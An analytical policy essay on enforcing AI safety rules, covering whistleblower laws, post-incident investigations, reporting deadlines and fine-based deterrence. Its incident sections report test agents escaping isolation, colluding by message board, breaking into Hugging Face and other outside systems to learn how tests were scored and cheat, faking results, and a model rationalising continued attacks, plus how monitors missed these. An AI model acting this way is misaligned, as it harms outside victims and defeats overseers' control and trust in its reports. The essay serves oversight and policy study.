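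Confidentiality terms especially hinder reports of neglect because the evidence is nearly always confidential. An employee would struggle to prove that a test didn't happen without revealing a schedule, message or log that the company may have good reason to keep from competitors. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

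Skipping a safety test may not violate any law. The United States has no general whistleblower statute for private companies. Federal protections mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, though Sayidali and colleagues name New York as an exception. Licensing would remove much of this uncertainty, because omitting a measure the licence required would itself be a breach. But an employee who thought the required measures were too weak would still have no breach to report.

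Even a law that protects employees who raise safety concerns is hard to use if an employee can't show why she was dismissed. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said that it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denies the discrimination. Her colleagues can't tell which account is true, and some may decide not to risk objecting themselves.

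### Protections in California and Europe

| | SB 53 | EU rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors and some others | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | A violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk | A breach of the AI Act | A violation of federal AI-related law, a substantial and specific danger, or a security vulnerability |
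| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | The company or a public authority, and in some circumstances the public | The company or the federal government |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | In force | Bill before Congress |

SB 53 protects employees who warn of a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues fairly criticise this threshold as too high. But SB 53 separately protects covered employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company has violated the law, and a large developer violates it by failing to follow its own published framework. If the developer has promised in its framework to run a test at every checkpoint, the engineer can report a missing one without arguing that anybody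 would have died.

An employee who reports that a developer has cut its testing has a weaker case if the developer's framework promises only "appropriate" testing, so vague commitments can discourage reports as well as make enforcement harder. However, the employee needs only reasonable cause and doesn't have to be right. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI employee who took the stricter reading of the framework would probably have had reasonable cause, because the wording supported that reading.

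SB 53 also requires large developers to provide a channel for anonymous internal reports, update the person who made the report every month, and normally brief officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to the company's action against her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. SB 53's employee protections might not cover a technician outside the safety teams, though California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government.

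The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds for believing the report is true, and they may go to an authority without telling the company first. If the employer penalizes them afterwards, it has to prove that it had another reason for doing so. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without plainly breaking it. That could help an employee whose company runs every required evaluation but makes them too weak to find anything.

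The AI Office opened its own reporting channel in November 2025, before these protections took effect in August 2026. People can write anonymously in any official EU language, and the Office can send them questions through an encrypted inbox without learning who they are. Follow-up questions matter because someone may at first report only that "some tests" did not happen.

Most frontier developers, however, are based in the United States, and the directive operates through the national laws of EU countries. An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's channel, but if her employer identified and dismissed her, she might have to rely on American law. SB 53 does not protect reports to foreign regulators.

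### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect people who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation or a serious danger, even if the danger is not illegal. It would also bar companies from using contracts signed before a dispute to force it into private arbitration.

The bill is especially relevant to security lapses, which outside tests can't detect. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill covers reports of weaknesses that could let a foreign government or anyone else steal AI technology. An engineer who found that too many people could copy a model's weights could report this before any theft.

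In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

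The draft Great American AI Act, which its authors have since split into 11 bills, also included whistleblower protections, but it would replace some state rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of one of the draft's authors expects it to bring California's frontier safety law under federal control. If Congress did this without keeping equivalent whistleblower rules, employees in California could have less protection than they do now.

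### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It said they had mishandled sensitive information. The three researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company, and Korbak and Balesni believe they were fired because of their safety work. None of them is known to have reported neglect to a regulator, but the case could affect how willing other employees are to talk to outside evaluators.

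Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. METR had contracted Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, to help with it. Balesni was separately working on a proposal for AI companies to keep their models' chains of thought readable, and he discussed it with Greenblatt, who had drafted a similar one.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, says security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to delete automatically. Balesni says investigators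 named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three fired researchers mishandled. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a company statement that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

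In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

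Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this from what is public. The company has a real interest in protecting its model designs, which Anthropic also withholds from METR. Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice for many researchers, as Korbak argues, but they also destroy evidence that might have cleared him. Mowshowitz strongly criticizes OpenAI in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* but accepts that it could have legal or ethical reasons for not explaining itself.

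Whoever is right, other employees are safest saying nothing to outsiders if they can't tell what the three did wrong. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody seems to have surveyed them, but the fear would be reasonable.

SB 53 would probably not have protected the employees' conversations with METR or Greenblatt, because neither is a government authority or a colleague. It might protect concerns they raised with managers, if those concerns met its conditions. A licensing law could close this gap by also protecting what employees tell approved evaluators.

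In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI has a list of staff approved to talk to Apollo Research, which makes this clear for some employees, but others might draw attention to themselves by asking to join it. As of early December, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the dismissals.

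### How often insiders expose wrongdoing

Nobody seems to have measured how often employees of AI developers report lapses, so the best available evidence comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004 and identified who exposed them. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, auditors for 10%, and the financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, for 7%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee claimed to have lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

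A study of known frauds can't show how many remain hidden. The same three economists estimated this in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. Its former clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny. If they had been no more dishonest than other companies, any extra fraud that came to light among them must have been the result of people looking harder. This gives

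share of fraud normally detected ≤ d / a

where d is the rate of detected fraud among other companies and a is the rate among Andersen's former clients. If the rates were 1% and 3%, for example, normal scrutiny would catch at most a third of frauds. It is an upper limit because even the close scrutiny may have missed some.

They estimated that about one third of frauds are detected, and that around 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year (95% confidence interval: 7% to 14%). Multiplying the two studies' results suggests that employees expose roughly 6% of all frauds, but this is a rough guide because the studies used different samples.

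AI developers differ from these companies in ways that could push the figure up or down. Fraud usually costs somebody money, and false accounts tend to become inconsistent, whereas a skipped evaluation may never cause harm that prompts questions. But many safety lapses are accidents, which staff have less reason to hide. AI researchers also seem unusually willing to speak out. Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition to slow AI development, and guessed that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier developers. However, signing a public petition with more than a thousand colleagues is much safer than reporting a missing test that only four people knew about.

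Money made a large difference in the fraud cases. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive a share of what it recovers. The Act often applies in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference may have other causes too, but it suggests that protection from dismissal is not the only thing that affects whether employees report fraud.

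Grassley's bill offers employees no rewards for reporting. The False Claims Act might cover a developer that sold a model to a federal agency while falsely claiming to maintain required security controls, but not one that skipped a safety test no agency had paid for. A licensing law could give employees a share of any fine. It could reduce the share for anyone who delayed reporting, to discourage employees from waiting while a lapse grew more serious and the likely fine rose.

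## Investigations after an incident

If no employee reports a lapse and no auditor finds it, the regulator may first learn of it when something goes wrong. Investigators then know roughly where and when to look, which auditors usually don't. The investigators work back from the harm through the safeguards that should have prevented it. OpenAI and Anthropic both had to do this in 2026, after their models broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

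### Working back from the harm

Suppose criminals use a licensed model to plan an attack on a hospital's computers, and the police find the conversations on a suspect's laptop.

The investigator first secures the logs. Many systems delete old records automatically, so she tells the developer to turn off deletion immediately. She also copies the settings of the live system, because engineers will soon start repairing it and may erase the evidence of what was wrong.

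She then rebuilds the sequence of events by matching the conversations on the laptop to the developer's records. This lets her confirm which version of the model answered, on which day and through which account.

Next she lists the safeguards that should have applied to the criminals' requests. For each one, she checks whether the licence required it on that day, whether it was running and, if so, whether it worked. The first answer is in the licence, and the second should be in the configuration records. For the third, she can send the same requests through a copy of the safeguard as it was at the time.

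She could reach any of these findings about a filter, for example:

- The developer dropped a required measure. An engineer turned the filter off in March and nobody turned it back on. This is neglect, even if it was an accident.
- The measure was present but failed. The filter was running, and the criminals found a new way past it.
- No rule required the measure. The licence demanded filters for biological weapons but not for hacking.

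The regulator should respond differently to each of the three cases, even though the hospital suffers the same harm in all of them and the model may have given the same answers. It might fine the developer in the first case, order a repair in the second and change the licence in the third. If it treated every incident as proof of neglect, it would punish careful developers and give every developer a reason to hide incidents.

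Leaving a known weakness unrepaired also counts as neglect, so the investigator has to find out what the company knew before the incident and when it learned it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent research model that it did not intend to release. The tests were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents built on the models escaped through flaws in a shared service that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, looking for material that would help them pass the tests.

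Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had had a security incident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity, and a day later staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

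OpenAI took a week after the break-in ended to discover that its own agents were responsible, and it confirmed this partly by comparing findings with the victim.

It had received several earlier warnings:

- In late May, agents reached the internet through the shared service. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and getting disallowed internet access.
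- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a hacking test. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, staff found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found.
- On 7 July the hacking tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

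Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says its incident response leaders did not realise in early July how significant the message board was.

The investigator's three questions give different answers for each safeguard:

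| Safeguard | Was it required? | Was it present? | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | OpenAI's published framework described it as the default | Yes | No, agents got around it through previously unknown flaws |
| Filters against hacking | No known rule required them during such tests | No, OpenAI had turned them off to measure the models' full abilities | Not applicable |
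| Monitoring of the models' reasoning | Disputed | It covered mainly internal coding, not research tests | Not applicable |
| Alerts and on-call staff | OpenAI's internal procedures are not public | Yes | The alert of 27 June worked, but staff let the test continue |

The isolation therefore appears to have been in place and failed, while no rule seems to have applied to the missing filters. OpenAI later ran one of its product safeguards, a model that reviews an agent's risky actions, on records of the attack. It found that the safeguard would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI ran both tests itself, and it had expanded the monitoring after learning what the attack looked like.

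OpenAI's handling of the warnings comes closest to neglect. It restarted the tests two days after finding that somebody had taken over a shared service, before it understood how the agents were cooperating. It did block the weaknesses it knew about, and the agents then used a different one. Whether the restart broke a required measure depends on what OpenAI's procedures required staff to do. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI violated its internal policies, but neglect has not been established. The FTC and the European Commission have asked for information, and neither seems to have published a finding.

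### What the outside investigators could examine

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they cooperated, and whether the test itself encouraged the behaviour.

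Investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and their main goal was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

The investigators could not query the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it stopped the investigators from rerunning the model with altered evidence to see what would have changed its behaviour. They also had to ask OpenAI for data in its infrastructure because they couldn't access it directly. OpenAI supplied more data on several occasions.

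For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 records of individual agents, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI gave them 1,196 records from a broader search. To check how complete these were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the record of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity. A regulator could check a developer's records the same way, by picking entries from one source and looking for their counterparts in another.

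Some of the evidence was unreliable. At least 96 of the records contained results that agents had faked, although all the fakes the investigators found were small experiments. By 19 July agents had gained administrator control of the service that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out. The investigators had far too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and found several errors in its work.

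For a regulator interested in neglect, the most important limit was that the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. It also excluded the events of May. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal start as 26 June, but says virtually all the agent records it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The investigators did not test whether OpenAI had neglected a safeguard, and their report neither accuses the company of neglect nor clears it.

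METR also acknowledges that, while drafting and editing, the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not depend on being invited back.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has also described a fuller investigation that would examine which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had taught the model to misbehave, and whether the planned repairs would address the causes. That could take weeks or months. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators already working inside the company could start sooner because they would have access and know the systems.

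A regulator may also have trouble getting the best evidence from the developer's own inquiry. Technical experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, assisted OpenAI's outside lawyers. American companies can sometimes withhold work that experts did for their lawyers, so a licence might need to require a separate factual report that the regulator can read.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

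Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how OpenAI's disclosure led the company to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

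The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before anyone at Anthropic knew about it. In the two cases where Anthropic managed to reach the victims, they hadn't noticed either.

The cause at Anthropic was simpler than at OpenAI. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environment, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left it connected to the internet. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. In one incident, a model published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed. In another, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model attacked that company.

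Anthropic wrote that checking the connections before the tests, or monitoring the logs during them, would have helped expose the problem sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) called the incidents a failure of operational security. The company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of the records.

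Random sampling is a poor way to find events this rare. The three incidents involved six runs out of the 141,006 that Anthropic searched. A 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Even then, a reviewer would have had to recognise the problem.

In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a set of tests that its first full search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. A letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic had added some monitoring by the time of the review, but it has said that OpenAI's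 disclosure prompted the review.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the cause. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. It later reran the incidents from partway through, with the evidence altered. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the harmful package, kept attacking when the evidence that its targets were real was made clearer, and stopped only when it was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that justified continuing.

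The change gives a regulator a second safeguard to investigate. Under the first account, the main question was who should have checked the internet connection. Investigators now also have to ask whether the models' safety training was adequate. A regulator that closed the case in July would not have examined that training.

Testing a missing measure on the evidence from an incident can also show that it would not have helped. Anthropic tried new software that searches models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the software also treated the model's claims that it was in a simulation as true. Other safeguards would have detected the incident, including the filters in Anthropic's released products, which the company had turned off for the tests.

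Anthropic admits that the test environment was not isolated as it was supposed to be. If a licence had required sealed tests, this lapse would have been an accidental breach, and the regulator would probably have held Anthropic responsible even though Irregular built the environment. But no licence existed, and no authority seems to have found that the company broke a legal duty. METR has begun an inquiry at Anthropic that is broader than the one at OpenAI. Its agreement with Anthropic lets employees share confidential information and runs for eight weeks, with the option to extend.

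According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, a test model from Anthropic submitted one visa application through a form on the US State Department's website in May and 19 more in August. The department processed none of them. The Polish radio station RMF24 reports in *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* that Anthropic detected these and other incidents, including a false report of a murder to the Philadelphia police, in late September. The first application therefore went undetected for about four months. The two accounts do not identify which safeguard should have stopped the model, so they do not establish neglect.

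### Reporting deadlines

Laws on incident reports could shorten the time before a regulator hears of a problem, but their deadlines generally start only when the developer learns of it. The table shows the main laws, and its last column shows how they would have applied if the deadline had started on 5 July 2026, when OpenAI found that it had lost control of its shared service.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | When the deadline starts | Report due if it started on 5 July |
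|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The company learns that its model was involved | 10 July, as a cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | 20 July |
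| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has happened | 8 July |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. A report under New York's deadline would have arrived three days before the break-in, and one under the EU's five-day deadline would have arrived the day before it. A report under California's 15-day deadline would have arrived a week after the attack ended.

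These rules, however, probably would not have covered the events of 5 July. New York's law was not yet in force. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that kill or injure somebody or cause a catastrophe, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", and a company might argue that losing control of an internal service, with no known harm to anyone outside, was not serious enough.

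A shorter deadline wouldn't have helped with Anthropic's tests either. The company didn't learn of the April incident until July, so it could have reported it three months after it happened and still met even a 72-hour deadline.

In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents immediately and repair the harm, calling this a national security duty and not an optional step. President Trump had set up the task force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Several news outlets described the statement as a new US government reporting requirement, but UA.News and RMF24 both note that no penalties were specified, and UA.News adds that it was unclear how the government would check compliance.

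MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that on 17 October Clayton described a reporting process as a central priority for the task force, which was still considering mandatory requirements. The task force had until 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation, to send Trump its recommendations. The October statement is therefore better understood as a demand from the White House than as a binding rule. Companies that want to stay on good terms with the administration may well comply, but a regulator could not fine a company for reporting late based on that statement alone.

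### How long a lapse can go without an incident

Most lapses don't cause an incident quickly. Suppose a weakened safeguard has a chance p of causing a reportable incident in any year, and that the years are independent. The chance of no incident in n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of an incident with a weakened safeguard is 2% a year, the chance of no incident in five years is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. A developer that weakened the safeguard would wait an average of 50 years for an incident that exposed the change. If it restored the safeguard after one year, the chance of no incident during that year would be 98%.

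A clean record is weak evidence that a developer has kept its safeguards in place. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a safeguard has been weakened, and that the chance of an incident each year is 0.2% if the safeguard is intact and 2% if it has been weakened. After five years without an incident, the regulator should lower its estimate of the chance that the safeguard has been weakened only from 50% to about 48%.

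A regulator is more likely to see an incident if it watches the whole industry. If ten developers have each weakened the same safeguard, there is about a 64% chance of at least one incident among them in five years. But an incident would expose only the developer that had it, and the regulator would have to inspect the other nine to find out that they had weakened the safeguard too.

These figures apply only if the lapse can cause an incident and somebody can trace the incident to it. Skipping an evaluation, for example, may only leave the developer unaware that its model is dangerous. If a criminal then uses the model, the police may never learn that an AI system was involved. Investigators also tend to look for what caused the specific harm. If a developer had let its monitoring lapse but a faulty filter caused the incident, they might have the filter repaired and never ask about the monitoring.

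### Near misses

Defenders of incident reporting would object that regulators don't have to wait for serious harm, because a lapse usually causes many small problems before a large one, and investigators can learn from each of them.

If the lapse in the example above causes 30 near misses for every reportable incident, it will cause 0.6 near misses a year on average, or three in five years. The chance of seeing no near misses in five years is about 5%, compared with a 90% chance of seeing no reportable incidents. The figure of 30 is invented, but a regulator that learns of near misses is more likely to see signs of a lapse whenever near misses are much more common than serious incidents.

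Events in the summer of 2026 give this argument some support. Anthropic found its three incidents within three days of OpenAI's disclosure, after missing them for months. It also found faulty settings in its other tests that models had used without compromising any outside system, so no victim would have reported them. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack wrote in an essay for Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, that the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one.

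But a near miss is reported only if somebody notices it and takes it seriously. If the developer notices only one in ten, the chance of five years without a report rises from 5% to about 74%. Nobody at Anthropic noticed any of its four incidents as they happened. OpenAI noticed several near misses in May, June and early July, and still restarted its tests. A duty to report them might have brought in somebody with less interest in keeping the tests on schedule. But OpenAI's specialists had looked into the alert of 27 June and decided the test could go on, and a regulator reading a short summary might have agreed.

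Developers also need a reason to report problems that nobody else would discover. In American aviation, for example, pilots who break a rule by accident can usually avoid a penalty if they report it within ten days to a confidential scheme run by NASA. An AI regulator could offer similar leniency for accidental lapses that a developer reports promptly, and withhold it if the developer knew about the lapse and kept quiet.

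A licence could also make the developer tell the regulator whenever a required safeguard stopped working for more than an hour, or a model reached a system outside its test environment, even if no harm followed. The second condition would have required OpenAI to report the internet access that one of its teams noticed in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

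## How often violations must be caught to deter them

Even careful inspectors, employees and investigators will miss some lapses, but a regulator may be able to prevent neglect without catching all of it. If a developer expects to lose more by being caught than it gains by dropping a safeguard, it has a reason to keep the safeguard, even if it probably wouldn't be caught.

### The condition for deterrence

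The economist Gary Becker gave this idea its standard form in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats offenders as people who weigh costs against benefits. In the simplest version, a firm obeys a rule if

p × F > G

To deter a firm from breaking a rule, the probability that it pays a penalty must be higher than its gain from the violation divided by the size of the penalty. If a firm gains $50 million by breaking the rule and the penalty is $200 million, the regulator has to penalise more than one violation in four. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, even penalising every violation would not deter the firm.

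The probability that a violation leads to a fine, p, depends on every step between the two. Suppose a regulator audits one in five developers each year, and each audit has a 28% chance of exposing the skipped evaluations, as in the earlier example of a developer that skipped two of 20. If half of the exposed cases lead to a fine, p is 0.2 × 0.28 × 0.5, or about 3%.

The formula assumes that the developer keeps its gain even when caught, as it would if it had released a model early. If the regulator can take the gain away, the threshold falls from G/F to G/(G + F).

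Many of the lapses that AI companies have disclosed were accidents. A penalty cannot directly deter an accident, such as a filter failing to restart after an update, but it can encourage the developer to spend more on checking its filters. Suppose regular checks cost $1 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a serious lapse from 20% to 2%. If each serious lapse carries a 30% chance of a $1.2 billion fine, the checks save the developer about $65 million a year in expected fines. With a $1 million fine, they save only $54,000 a year, so the fine alone would not justify their cost.

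### What a developer gains by cutting measures

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much a frontier developer gains by neglecting safety and security measures. The gains come in money, time and performance, and they probably differ a lot from one measure to another.

The direct financial saving may be modest. Evaluations use far less computing power than training, so their main cost is skilled staff. Twenty specialists at $500,000 a year each would cost $2.5 million for three months. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million in 2024 and projected it would reach $1 billion by 2027, so the saving would be a small part of the budget.

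Saving time could be worth far more. If a new model would add $2.6 billion a year to a developer's profits, releasing it a week earlier is worth $50 million, but only if a delay would lose that week's profit rather than postpone it. The profit would be lost if a rival were going to overtake the model on a certain date regardless of when it was released. It would be postponed if customers would wait and the model would stay on sale a week longer.

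A developer might also gain performance by loosening a filter or removing some safety fine-tuning, because its model would refuse fewer harmless requests. Only the developer is likely to know how many customers this would attract.

Some measures protect the developer as well as the public, so the developer has its own reasons to keep them. A company that stops guarding its model weights could have a model it spent $1 billion on stolen. It still may not spend enough on security, because it would not bear all the harm a thief could do with the model.

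A regulator therefore has to work with a range of estimates for what a developer gains from a violation. The $50 million figure is an illustration. A week's head start could plausibly be worth that much, but skipping a single test is unlikely to save that much in salaries.

### How the maximum fines compare

The European Union has the largest fines. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies to wrong or incomplete answers to the Commission's requests.

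California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue to recover them. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*, 2026).

California and New York both considered larger penalties than they enacted. Amendments reduced SB 53's maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. An earlier version of New York's law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 1422* (2026), also had penalties of up to $10 million. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

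The table applies these maximums to a developer that has a turnover of $40 billion, spends $1 billion on computing power to train a model, and gains $50 million from neglect.

| Rule | Maximum fine | How often the regulator must penalise neglect to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion | More than about 4% of the time |
| California's SB 53, one violation | $1 million | No rate is enough |
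| New York's RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | No rate is enough |
| New York's RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | No rate is enough |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), first violation | $100 million | More than 50% of the time |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), later violation | $300 million | More than about 17% of the time |

The state figures depend on how a court counts violations. If it treated 20 skipped evaluations as 20 violations, the maximum penalty under SB 53 would rise to $20 million, which is still less than the gain from skipping them. In New York, the total could reach $58 million if the court counted 19 of the 20 as later violations, but the state would then have to win at least 86% of the time to deter the developer.

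The European fine's low threshold of 4% applies only if the Commission imposes the maximum. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and it has to keep the fine proportionate. A fine of a tenth of the maximum would raise the threshold to about 42%. The rule is also weaker against smaller companies. A developer with a turnover of $1 billion would pay at most $30 million, so a violation that gained it $50 million would be profitable even if it were caught.

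Small fines can still deter violations that save little money. A $1 million fine would deter a developer from skipping a test to save $200,000 if it thought the chance of paying was above 20%. Lawsuits, bad publicity and lost customers may cost a company more than the fine. But all of these costs, including the fine, arise only if somebody discovers the lapse.

Congress could also change the state rules. No federal statute had overridden state AI laws by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar new substantive duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors now wants to let states keep rules more protective than the federal ones.

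### Losing the licence

Under a licensing regime, the regulator could also stop the developer from selling the model. Suppose one model brings in half of a $40 billion turnover and half of that income is profit. Suspending its licence for a month would cost the developer about $830 million, and revoking it for a year would cost $10 billion. A developer that gained $50 million from neglect would be deterred if it expected more than a 6% chance of suspension or more than a 0.5% chance of revocation.

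The threat of losing a licence deters a developer only if it believes the regulator would carry it out. The regulator might hesitate, because hospitals, software companies and government offices may depend on the model, and shutting it off would punish them for something the developer did. If the regulator revoked the licence in only one proven case out of 20, the expected penalty after discovery would fall from $10 billion to $500 million, and the regulator would have to catch more than 10% of violations to deter them. The closest European power is in Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". A minor lapse might not meet that standard.

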